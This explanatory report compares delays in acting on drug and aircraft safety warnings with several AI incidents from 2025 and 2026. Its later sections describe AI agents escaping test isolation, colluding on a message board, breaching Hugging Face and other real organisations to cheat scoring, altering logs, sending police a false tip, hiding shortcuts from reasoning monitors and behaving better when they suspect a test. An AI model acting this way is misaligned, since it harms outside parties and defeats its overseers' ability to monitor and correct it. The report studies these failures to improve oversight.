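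It also works poorly when the harm is deliberate. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not disclose how often they try.

### Forecasting rare behaviour before release

All these methods detect failures only after they happen. In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic described a way to forecast some of them. The rule of three uses only the fact that nothing went wrong in a test, while their method also uses how close each query came to producing a failure.

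A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a harmless answer 9,999 times and a dangerous one the next. Testers can estimate the probability of a dangerous answer by repeating the query. They can also calculate the probability of a specific answer directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. They do this for a sample of queries and use the riskiest ones to measure how quickly the highest risk rises as the sample grows. If the rise is regular, they can extrapolate from it to estimate the highest risk among a much larger number of queries.

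Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing instructions for a weapon, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 10,000. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase, the forecast looks like this:

| Number of different queries | Chance that the riskiest one produces the instructions |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 100 million |
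| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |
| 1 million (forecast) | about 1 in 3 |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But a million different queries would probably include at least one that produces the instructions about a third of the times it is asked.

Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could work for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. A developer could therefore use 10,000 test queries to make a forecast for 10 million, which is useful but still far fewer than a popular chatbot handles. The test queries must also resemble the ones people will send. Testing single questions reveals little about a conversation of thousands of messages, and someone trying to misuse a model will search for the riskiest query instead of arriving at it by chance.

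Testers also have to decide in advance which behaviour to measure. They could have used the method to forecast how often a chatbot would encourage self-harm, because they can recognise that in an answer, but not to find a failure nobody had thought of. They also could not have used it to find a failure like the sepsis model's, where each answer looks reasonable and testers would need the patients' records to see that it was wrong.

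## How long it takes to act on a warning: drug withdrawals and aircraft directives

After a regulator or manufacturer learns of a failure, people keep using the product until someone has explained the failure, chosen a remedy and carried it out. For drugs, this has typically taken years. Aviation regulators can ground a fleet within days of a crash, but in several cases they or the manufacturer had received a clear warning long before it.

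### Drug withdrawals

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers medicines that companies or regulators withdrew because of adverse reactions, almost all of them between 1953 and 2013. For each medicine, it compares the year of launch, the year someone first reported the reaction, and the year of the first withdrawal in any country.

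| Median interval | All 462 drugs | Drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 years | 4 years |
| First reported reaction to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

The first two rows don't add up to the third because each median can come from a different drug. The delays also varied widely. About a quarter of the drugs launched after 1960 came off the market in at least one country in the same year as the first report, but for another quarter, no country acted for at least eight years.

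When an adverse reaction was reported sooner after a drug's launch, the time from that report to the drug's withdrawal was no shorter. Better reporting can therefore produce earlier warnings without speeding up the response to them.

Onakpoya and colleagues found that the time from launch to withdrawal had shortened over the decades, but part of this trend probably comes from how they selected the drugs. They searched for withdrawals up to the end of 2014, so a drug launched in 2005 could be included only if it was withdrawn within about nine years, while one launched in 1965 could be included even if it had stayed on sale for almost 50.

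A long interval doesn't prove that a regulator was slow, because the first report may describe a single patient whose illness was a coincidence. But regulators usually didn't wait for a large study. For 71% of the drugs, the best evidence available before the withdrawal was case reports. The share was 35% for drugs launched from 2000 onward, but there were only 26 of these.

*Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency* cites a study with a much shorter estimate, a median of about one year from first report to withdrawal. The two studies may have covered different drugs or started counting from different reports. Counting from the first suspicion gives a longer delay than counting from the first convincing case.

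The first withdrawal also rarely ends the harm, since only 43 of the 462 drugs were withdrawn worldwide and 179 were withdrawn in just one country. African countries withdrew fewer of the drugs than countries on any other continent, and usually acted later than European or North American countries.

Most safety problems lead to a warning instead of a withdrawal. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017, as described by Fricker for the medical news site ecancer) followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. By February 2017, the agency had taken 123 safety actions on them: 61 boxed warnings, which are the most prominent kind on an American drug label, 59 safety announcements and three withdrawals. About 31% of the drugs had at least one such action within ten years of approval, and the median time from approval to the first action was 4.2 years.

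Cancer drugs that the FDA approves early, before full evidence of their benefit, often need new warnings sooner. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 such drugs had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. This share is more than twice Downing's, but the two aren't directly comparable because this study also counted ordinary additions to a label's list of warnings.

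None of these studies can separate the time spent working out whether a drug caused the harm from the time spent deciding what to do about it. In practice the two overlap, as when Merck and the FDA discussed whether naproxen explained the extra heart attacks in the Vioxx trial. Aircraft investigations record who knew what and when, so it is easier to see how long each step took.

### From a defect report to a grounded aircraft

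Aviation regulators use the term "continued airworthiness" for the work of keeping a type of aircraft safe after they have certified it. In the United States, it starts with the defect reports that airlines and manufacturers must send to the FAA. Manufacturers must report, for example, any significant failure of the aircraft's main structure caused by metal fatigue or corrosion.

The manufacturer then advises airlines what to do. It normally uses a service letter for routine information, a service bulletin for a more important problem, and an alert service bulletin for one that could be critical to safety. Airlines don't have to follow this advice unless the regulator makes it compulsory.

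The regulator estimates the risk from how often the fault is likely to occur across the fleet, how often it would cause a crash, and how many people would die. If the risk is too high, it issues an airworthiness directive. A directive is legally a regulation, so the FAA normally publishes a proposal, invites comments and then issues a final rule. This can be slow. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Helicopters* (2026) appeared on 2 January 2026 under a project number from 2023. When waiting would be too dangerous, the FAA can skip the proposal and send an emergency directive straight to operators.

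The FAA issues roughly 300 directives a year. It numbers them in sequence, and the helicopter directive from December 2025 came 277 numbers after the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2025), from that January. The long-term average may be higher, since AI Analytics' *FAA Federal Register Final Rules* counts 12,805 directives since 1994, or nearly 400 a year.

Boeing alone sends the FAA about 4,000 reports a year, according to Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026). About half concern potential safety issues, and between 50 and 100 lead to directives, which are binding. That is at most one report in 40. The proportion may be sensible, because most defects are minor and every repair takes an aircraft out of service, but the system depends on people correctly identifying the reports that need a directive.

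A directive also gives airlines time to comply, since they can't bring every aircraft into a hangar at once. The FAA's *Boeing 747-122* describes a case in which people died during this period. On 10 March 1987, the forward cargo door of a Pan Am 747 came partly open after take-off from London. The metal parts meant to lock its latches in place had bent. Almost 16 months later, the FAA ordered airlines to reinforce these parts with steel. United Airlines scheduled the work on one of its 747s for April 1989. On 24 February 1989, that aircraft's cargo door tore off over the Pacific and nine passengers were sucked out. The FAA shortened the deadline five weeks later.

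Investigators thought ground staff had accidentally wound the door latches open by hand in the Pan Am incident, but they were probably wrong. After a submersible recovered the United door from the seabed in 1990, the evidence pointed to an electrical fault. Yet the FAA had chosen a remedy meant to keep the latches closed whether a person or a motor tried to open them. A regulator doesn't always need the right explanation if its remedy works against several possible causes.

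### The DC-10 cargo door

The FAA had already had a much worse experience with a cargo door. On 12 June 1972, the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 came off at about 11,750 feet near Windsor, Ontario. Air rushed out of the cargo hold, and the pressure in the cabin above pushed part of the floor down onto the cables that controlled the tail. The crew landed by varying engine thrust, and all 67 people on board survived.

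Investigators soon found that the door had failed because its latches had not fully closed. A worker could still force the handle shut, and the cockpit warning light would then go out. The NTSB recommended a new locking mechanism that would make this impossible, and a way to limit the damage to the floor if a door did fail.

The FAA drafted an emergency directive but never released it. According to Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009), the FAA's administrator had spoken personally with the president of McDonnell Douglas's Douglas division, and they agreed that the problem didn't call for one. The manufacturer instead issued service bulletins, which many airlines followed voluntarily.

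On 3 March 1974, almost 21 months after the Windsor accident, the same type of door came off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 shortly after it left Paris. The cabin was fuller than at Windsor, and the floor collapsed under the weight and severed the control cables. The aircraft crashed 77 seconds later, killing all 346 people on board. The FAA issued a directive 96 hours after the crash, requiring airlines to do work that the manufacturer had described in bulletins shortly after the first accident. Regulators had learned little about the door that they could not have known in 1972.

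It is less certain that a directive in 1972 would have saved the Turkish aircraft. McDonnell Douglas's records showed that it had made all three modifications before delivery, but the aircraft lacked a support plate that would have stopped anyone forcing the handle. The FAA doubts that a directive would have prevented the crash, because anyone checking the records would have concluded that the aircraft complied.

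This argument is fair for the door but weaker for the floor. The aircraft might have survived the loss of its door if the FAA had also acted on the NTSB's other recommendation. The FAA did not require stronger or better-vented floors until 1975, when it applied the rule to the large passenger jets of four manufacturers. The French commission that investigated the crash concluded that regulators should use a directive whenever safety is at serious risk, whatever the cost.

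### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so most pilots first heard of it after the crash.

The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November, nine days after the crash. The agency reminded pilots how to respond if the aircraft pushed its own nose down, but did not name MCAS. The software stayed in use while Boeing worked on a correction.

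On 3 December, the FAA completed an analysis of what would happen if nobody corrected the fault. The agency predicted as many as 15 further fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, which it expected to grow to 4,800 aircraft. Gizmodo reports the predicted death toll as 2,920.9. The FAA let the MAX keep flying, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people. The agency then did a second assessment and grounded the aircraft.

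The FAA told Roll Call (2019) that it had used the December analysis to confirm that a directive was the right response. The prediction of 15 crashes makes this sound reckless, but those crashes were spread over decades. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, they will fly for 144,000 aircraft-years in total, so 15 crashes would mean one in every 9,600 aircraft-years. Fewer than 400 aircraft were in service by March 2019, according to PBS, so they flew for at most 106 aircraft-years in the 97 days between the analysis and the second crash:

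106 / 9,600 ≈ 1%

By its own estimate, then, the FAA was accepting a risk of about 1% while it waited for new software.

The MAX's record suggested the risk was much higher. Airlines had been flying it for less than 18 months when the Lion Air aircraft crashed. Even if all 400 aircraft had been in service from the start, that would be one crash in 600 aircraft-years, or 16 times the rate the FAA predicted. At that rate, the chance of another crash within 97 days was about 16%. A single crash is too little evidence to establish a rate, but it was a good reason to question the FAA's estimate.

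The FAA's estimate also assumed, optimistically, that 99 of every 100 crews would respond correctly within ten seconds, despite what AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) describes as a cacophony of alarms. If only 90 of every 100 did, the same number of malfunctions would cause 150 crashes instead of 15.

Boeing had evidence against this assumption. The House Transportation Committee's final report describes a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and considered the outcome catastrophic. Boeing had not disclosed this result to the FAA, so the agency asked the right question without evidence that could have changed the answer.

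Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the crashes, told Congress that the decision had not achieved the result it needed to, but he declined to call it a mistake. Aerospace America reports that the agency had believed its emergency directive was enough. The directive was weak because it left the fault in place and relied on pilots to deal with it in seconds.

### UPS Flight 2976

On 4 November 2025, the left engine came off a UPS MD-11 cargo plane during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky. The plane crashed into an industrial area, killing its three crew members and 12 people on the ground.

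An MD-11's wing engine hangs from a pylon. At the back of the pylon, two metal lugs hold a round bearing, and a bolt through the bearing attaches the pylon to the wing. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* reports that a steel ring around the bearing had cracked from fatigue along a groove and broken in two. The broken ring changed the load on the lugs, which then also cracked.

Boeing, which bought the MD-11's designer in 1997, first heard of a broken ring in 2002, on an aircraft that also had a bent lug. Boeing recommended replacing the parts, but investigators found no evidence that it had reviewed the failure as a safety issue, and it no longer has its original analysis.

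In September 2007, mechanics found both a broken ring and a cracked lug on another operator's aircraft. Boeing's safety board decided this was not a safety issue, because it believed that one lug would hold if the other failed and that the cracks would barely grow. An FAA adviser, Melanie Violette, testified that information about the cracked lug never reached the formal review process. If it had, she said, the decision might have been very different.

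Boeing designed a new bearing without the groove and recommended it to airlines in a 2008 service letter, a type of notice that airlines normally treat as routine. In February 2011 it updated the letter to describe four failures on three aircraft. Boeing stated that a broken ring would not endanger a flight, and it did not prohibit airlines from fitting the old bearing again. It did not mention damage to the lugs in either version. UPS reviewed both and decided it didn't need to act.

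Jeff Guzzetti, a former crash investigator, pointed out to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that McDonnell Douglas had called the failure of this kind of ring a "safety of flight condition" in a 1980 service bulletin. Boeing inherited this better judgement but sent airlines the opposite conclusion in 2011.

Replacing the bearings can itself be dangerous. In 1979, mechanics removed an engine from an American Airlines DC-10 to carry out service bulletins, one of which called for new bearings in the same part of the pylon. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10* explains that they damaged the pylon while refitting the engine with a forklift, and the engine later came off during take-off from Chicago. A manufacturer has to weigh the danger of a repair against that of leaving a part alone, but Boeing appears to have left these bearings alone mainly because it underestimated what a failure would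 do.

The reports were also split between Boeing and the FAA. Investigators found ten earlier bearing failures. Boeing had received reports of seven and the FAA of four, but only two had reached both, and one had reached neither. Boeing opened one formal case, which covered two of the failures. Under today's procedures, similar failures would lead to several cases, which might prompt the FAA to look for a pattern.

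In 2014, at Boeing's request, the FAA raised the limit for the first advanced inspection of the lugs and other parts from 19,900 flights to 29,260. Yet the aircraft with the cracked lug in 2007 had made only 6,058 flights. Boeing had supported its request with a calculation of how long the parts should last, and the FAA relied heavily on Boeing's analysis.

After the crash, UPS inspected its 26 MD-11s and found broken rings on three. Boeing had said the existing visual inspections were enough to find this kind of failure. Some of the rings may have broken since the last inspection, but finding three at once suggests that broken rings were fairly common.

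The FAA grounded the MD-11 by emergency directive within days, before anyone had established why the engine had come off. AVweb's *FAA Expands MD-11 Grounding to DC-10 and MD-10* reports that a week later, with the cause still unknown, the FAA extended the order to the MD-10 and the DC-10, which have similar pylons. In May 2026 it allowed the MD-11 to fly again with new bearings and more frequent inspections, but UPS had already retired its MD-11s.

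### The Washington collision

The January 2025 collision between an army helicopter and an airliner near Reagan National Airport did not require any part to fail. Helicopters followed a charted route along the Potomac that passed beneath the approach to one of the runways. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) told Congress that a helicopter flying at the route's maximum height of 200 feet along the eastern shore would have about 75 feet between it and a landing aircraft. The gap would be smaller if the helicopter strayed towards the middle of the river.

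A military helicopter and a regional jet had nearly collided in the same place in 2013. In response, a working group of air traffic controllers proposed that the FAA move or remove that part of the route, and it made further proposals in later years. Members recalled that senior managers never explained why they had not adopted the idea. The controllers also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying that "hotspots" referred to hazards on the ground.

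KBIA (2025) reports that helicopters and airliners came close to each other 15,214 times during a period with 944,179 commercial flights at the airport. That is about one close approach for every 62 flights. In 85 cases, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

Homendy at first attributed these data to voluntary reports. But the total matches the average of 390 a month that the NTSB's final analysis attributes to ARIA, an FAA system that automatically searches for risky situations. Airline pilots had filed only about 18 reports a year in one of the main voluntary programmes about close calls with helicopters near the airport. Not every approach that ARIA counted was a close call, so the two figures can't show what share of close calls pilots reported, but automatic searching clearly produced far more evidence.

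The FAA made little use of it. ARIA generated 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and the staff who reviewed them classified none as a near midair collision. They mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. Controllers routinely let helicopter pilots take responsibility for seeing and avoiding other aircraft, so two aircraft could come dangerously close while everyone followed the approved procedure.

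The record was far too short to show that the route was acceptable, though the lack of collisions may have made it look safe. By the rule of three, 15,214 close approaches without a collision show only that the chance of one was below about 1 in 5,000 each time. At 390 close approaches a month, that upper limit would still allow almost one collision a year.

Some people who might have acted did not see the data. In 2024, Congress added ten daily flights at the airport, apparently without knowing about the near misses, according to Insurance Journal's *Close Calls at National Airport Raised Questions. Why Were No Changes Made?* (2025). The army did not ask the FAA for data on close approaches, and its pilots had filed no reports of near collisions in the area.

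The FAA immediately restricted helicopters around the airport, and deleted the dangerous part of the route from its charts on 14 March 2025, 44 days after the collision. Wider changes have taken longer. Some of the 50 recommendations the NTSB made in January 2026 were still open that July, when Homendy (2026) said in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that all of them were necessary.

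### Noticing, explaining and deciding

The time between a warning and the disaster that followed can be divided into the time spent noticing the problem, explaining it, and deciding on a remedy strong enough to stop it.

| Case | Noticing | Explaining | Deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10 door | Immediate | Soon after the first accident | Almost 21 months without a binding order |
| 747 door | Immediate | Probably wrong, but the remedy suited either cause | Almost 16 months to a directive, then nearly 8 months in which United had not done the work |
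| 737 MAX | Immediate | Mostly within days, but the FAA overestimated how well pilots would cope | Four months with a weak remedy |
| UPS 2976 | Boeing knew in 2002, but nobody had all the reports | Wrong for 23 years | Within days, once an engine had come off |
| Washington | Controllers knew by 2013, while managers left most of the data unused | Controllers had identified the route as the problem | More than 11 years |

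The time taken to notice the danger accounted for little of the delay with the two cargo doors or the MAX, because the first accident or incident was impossible to miss. It mattered more with the MD-11 and in Washington, where the evidence was divided between organisations or went unread. Even in those cases, someone with relevant expertise had seen the danger many years before the disaster.

The most damaging mistake in the UPS case was Boeing's belief that the second lug would hold. Boeing could have checked this belief against the damaged lugs that operators had already found. More reports of broken rings would not have helped much while Boeing still believed that a broken ring was harmless.

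The DC-10 and Washington delays were mainly delays in deciding what to do. Both times, people close to the problem proposed a suitable remedy, and more senior people rejected it or settled for less. After the disaster, the FAA acted within days. The danger was no better understood than before, but the deaths made it harder to justify doing nothing.

These cases can't show how often continued airworthiness fails, because they all ended in disaster. When a directive prevents a crash, there is no accident to investigate. Regulators may also have been right to take no action on most of the thousands of other reports they received. The drug studies cover many more products, but Onakpoya and colleagues included only drugs that were eventually withdrawn.

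An AI provider with searchable logs could notice a failure quickly and replace the model faster than United could reinforce its doors, much as airlines quickly corrected the software on Airbus A320s in 2025. But faster monitoring would not have made the FAA release its DC-10 directive or made Boeing question its analysis of the lugs. If an AI company misjudges how serious a failure is, or its managers are reluctant to withdraw a profitable model, the model could stay in use long after someone notices the problem.

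## How long AI failures have gone unnoticed, and whether models can hide them

In five cases from 2025 and 2026, people who could act on an AI failure took between two days and about seven months to learn of it. AI companies should be able to notice failures quickly, because they can record almost everything their models do.

| Case | First occurrence | Who noticed | Delay | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
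| GPT-4o's flattering update | 25 April 2025 | Users | About two days | OpenAI began restoring the old version on 28 April |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside system | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August | About seven months | Anthropic searched far more of its records |
| Three other Claude models break into outside systems | April 2026 for the earliest | Anthropic, on 24 July | About three months for the earliest | Anthropic had stopped all its cyber tests the day before |
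| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face by 13 July, OpenAI on 20 July | About two days for Hugging Face, nine for OpenAI | OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July and stopped running the main model by 25 July |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic, on 28 September | 72 days | Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal tests |

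All but the first of these failures occurred in testing, so they show how well developers watch the systems they are running, not how quickly anyone would notice a failure in a released product. Failures should be easier to notice in testing, because the developer holds all the records and has no customer privacy to protect. But the companies believed the cyber tests were sealed off from the outside world, so they had switched off some safeguards and watched those tests less closely.

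### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version praised bad ideas and encouraged people to act on their anger. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a post OpenAI published a week later, says that the automated tests had looked good and that people in a trial with a small share of users had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release.

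Users posted examples over the weekend. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The failure was easy to notice because it showed up in ordinary conversations with a very large number of people. The trial had failed to reveal it because people often enjoy flattery, and a test of what they liked counted the flaw as an improvement. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

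### Anthropic's cyber tests

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack. In a common test, the model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access during these tests. But the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, and several models attacked real organisations.

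Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the first cases were discovered. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Anthropic began checking its records two days later, and by the following day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The earliest dated from April. At first Anthropic could reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

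Outsiders noticed part of one attack. Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's automatic checks removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 systems had installed it. The removal did not alert Anthropic, which later had to tell PyPI where the package had come from.

In a letter to Amodei, Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, argued that Anthropic had given no sign that its own systems would ever have caught these incidents (Casar, 2026). He is right that Anthropic's review began only after a competitor's disclosure, though Anthropic calls the review proactive and did find the cases before the victims complained. Once Anthropic started looking, it needed about a day, so nobody had looked properly for nearly all of the three-month delay.

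Reading a small sample of the records would probably not have helped. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs. If a reviewer had read a random 1% of the runs, the chance of including at least one of those six would have been

1 − 0.99^6 ≈ 6%

The reviewer would have had to read about 39% of them for a 95% chance. A random sample works well for a popular chatbot, because a rare failure soon happens hundreds of times. But in a testing programme, a serious failure may happen only once, so a developer has to search everything.

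Even a search meant to cover everything can miss incidents if the searchers don't know where all the records are. Anthropic's first scan missed a batch of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering records for METR, which it had asked to investigate, and discovered a fourth incident, from January.

According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the model in that run accidentally disabled its own target, so it could not complete the exercise. It tried to give up, but a flaw in the test prevented it from stopping. It then broke into a real organisation's system, gained administrator access and read one person's private information. The run ended only when the model used up its computing budget.

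Anthropic next searched about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

### A false tip to the police

A less serious failure took more than two months to surface. Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. Late on 18 July, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene.

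According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police department had flagged the tip as spam and never passed it to detectives, so it did no known harm, but the police called the delay unacceptable. They had no reason to suspect an AI model, so they depended on Anthropic to tell them.

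Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal tests. This is broader than a rule against submitting forms, because it also covers mistakes nobody has thought to forbid. The drawback is that a model never tested on the live internet will first use it after release.

The same disclosure covered the 20 visa applications that a Claude model sent to the State Department. Some date from August, after Anthropic had begun reviewing its cyber tests. Anthropic had tightened control of the tests that looked most dangerous, but failures still occurred in tests that seemed harmless. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that by the end of August the company had extended its monitoring to most other internal work by its most advanced AI agents.

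### The weeks before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents were also taking a hacking test. OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet and from each other, but they got around both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

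The agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on the 13th and announced on the 16th that someone had attacked it. On the 17th, OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible, and it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July because of what agents were doing to its own systems. Staff then found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack.

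By that count, OpenAI took nine days to learn of the breach. But the behaviour that led to it was older, and staff had seen parts of it several times, as the company's own technical report shows:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access that it was not supposed to have.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the hacking test. They worked out that the agents were using an internal software service to exchange messages, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
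- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded that service, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it and fixed the weaknesses they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day.

If the failure was the agents' escape onto the internet, OpenAI detected it almost immediately in May but then took almost eight weeks to understand what it had seen. In early July, leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the agents were communicating on a large scale, or why that mattered. This resembles the MD-11 bearings case more than thalidomide, because people inside the company had the evidence but did not recognise what it meant.

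OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, and at least nine days before the real alarm. This is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim after studying this attack in detail, and a monitor may do worse on an attack nobody has seen before.

An earlier alarm would also have helped only if someone had stopped the test, and the alert in June had not led anyone to do that. OpenAI's new procedure tries to fix this by expecting staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying while it studied the risk. If false alarms are common, the rule will be disruptive, and staff may be tempted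 to dismiss alerts too quickly.

### Whether a model can hide a failure

In the cases of thalidomide, Vioxx and the 737 MAX, people withheld or left out evidence that others needed. An AI agent may be able to change the records of its own actions, which a drug cannot do, and it also writes some of the evidence that investigators use.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the records examined in the Hugging Face case. All the alterations they found were small, but they could not rule out that they had missed subtler ones. They relied for much of their analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They did not catch it lying, but they noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, which may have made its summaries too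 charitable.

OpenAI's report is more reassuring, concluding that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. This could be consistent with METR's finding if the monitors read a different copy of the record from the one METR received, but neither report establishes whether they did. Both reports say the agents were mainly trying to fool the test's automated scoring, and METR did not see any agent reasoning about deceiving human investigators. This is only mildly comforting, because an agent that can deceive a scoring program might later use the same skill on a person.

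The investigation was also less independent than an NTSB inquiry into a plane crash, which does not require the manufacturer's invitation. Three people worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI agreed the questions with them, set the period they could examine and could remove confidential information from the report. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators write that they knew a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders again and that this affected some drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. When they pointed out gaps in the material, OpenAI increased the number of records it gave them from about 285 to about 1,300.

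### What models leave out of their reasoning

Most current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use other AI models to search this text for signs of trouble. The method works only if the reasoning mentions what the model is doing.

Google showed how training can undermine it in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). In one training run, it penalised the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly less often, but more often took them without mentioning them. Counting only the shortcuts it discussed would have given a misleading picture of how common they were. Yudkowsky had warned of this effect, and Google gives it as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic has also tried to design its new monitoring of training so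 that models do not learn to evade it.

A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents. But when it ran its new monitors on the old records, those that read a model's reasoning after the event missed the attack by Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed. Those monitors caught the other incidents, and a separate set that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

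People at Anthropic had made much the same mistake. In July, the company wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's motives. Anthropic later reran parts of the Mythos 5 record with clearer signs that the targets were real, and the model usually attacked anyway, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted the evidence in a way that justified continuing, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs.

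In the January incident, the model's reasoning treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise 87% of the time and raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else only 1% of the time. A monitor that searched the reasoning for signs that the model was knowingly doing wrong would have found very few, so it would also have needed to check the model's actions.

### Models that recognise a test

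A model could also hide a failure by behaving well whenever it thinks someone is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied this after Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during one of the institute's tests in July 2026. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it reports that newer Claude models attacked less often in replays of the scenario but more often said they were being tested.

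That makes the improvement hard to interpret. Suppose an older model never suspects a test and attacks in 80% of runs. A newer model has the same tendency, but it recognises five out of eight tests and always behaves well in those. Testers would see it attack in 30% of runs (0.8 × 3/8) and might conclude that it was much safer, although it would attack as often as the old one whenever it did not suspect a test.

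Anthropic's own experiments produced similar figures, but the results don't fit this explanation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs of one simulated scenario, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating that the setting was simulated. Recognising a test seems to have made bad behaviour easier to justify here, which could mean that the models would behave better in real use. The experiments can't show whether that is true, because the setting really was a simulation. They also don't show that the models were deliberately putting on an act.

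### The failures that nobody has found

People did discover all these failures, which is the best reply to worries about concealment. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems and kept enough evidence to help OpenAI trace it. Anthropic's records still showed a break-in seven months later, though the company found it only because it was preparing to share the records with METR. Independent researchers drew attention to what OpenAI's agents had done on RubyGems about four months after it happened. An agent that alters its developer's logs may still leave traces on a victim's computer, so having several separate sources of evidence makes concealment harder.

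But this list includes only failures that someone discovered. The agents in these cases often described their plans openly or left obvious traces, so the list may consist mainly of clumsy failures. Victims also cannot be relied on to notice an attack. Hugging Face noticed its attacker within days, but two of the organisations that Claude attacked noticed nothing until Anthropic called.

Ecologists have a way to estimate how many animals they have missed. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of a second catch already have marks. If the two catches are independent, the total is roughly the size of the first catch multiplied by the size of the second, divided by the number caught both times. Anthropic's first scan found three incidents, and its much larger search found four, including the same three:

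3 × 4 / 3 = 4

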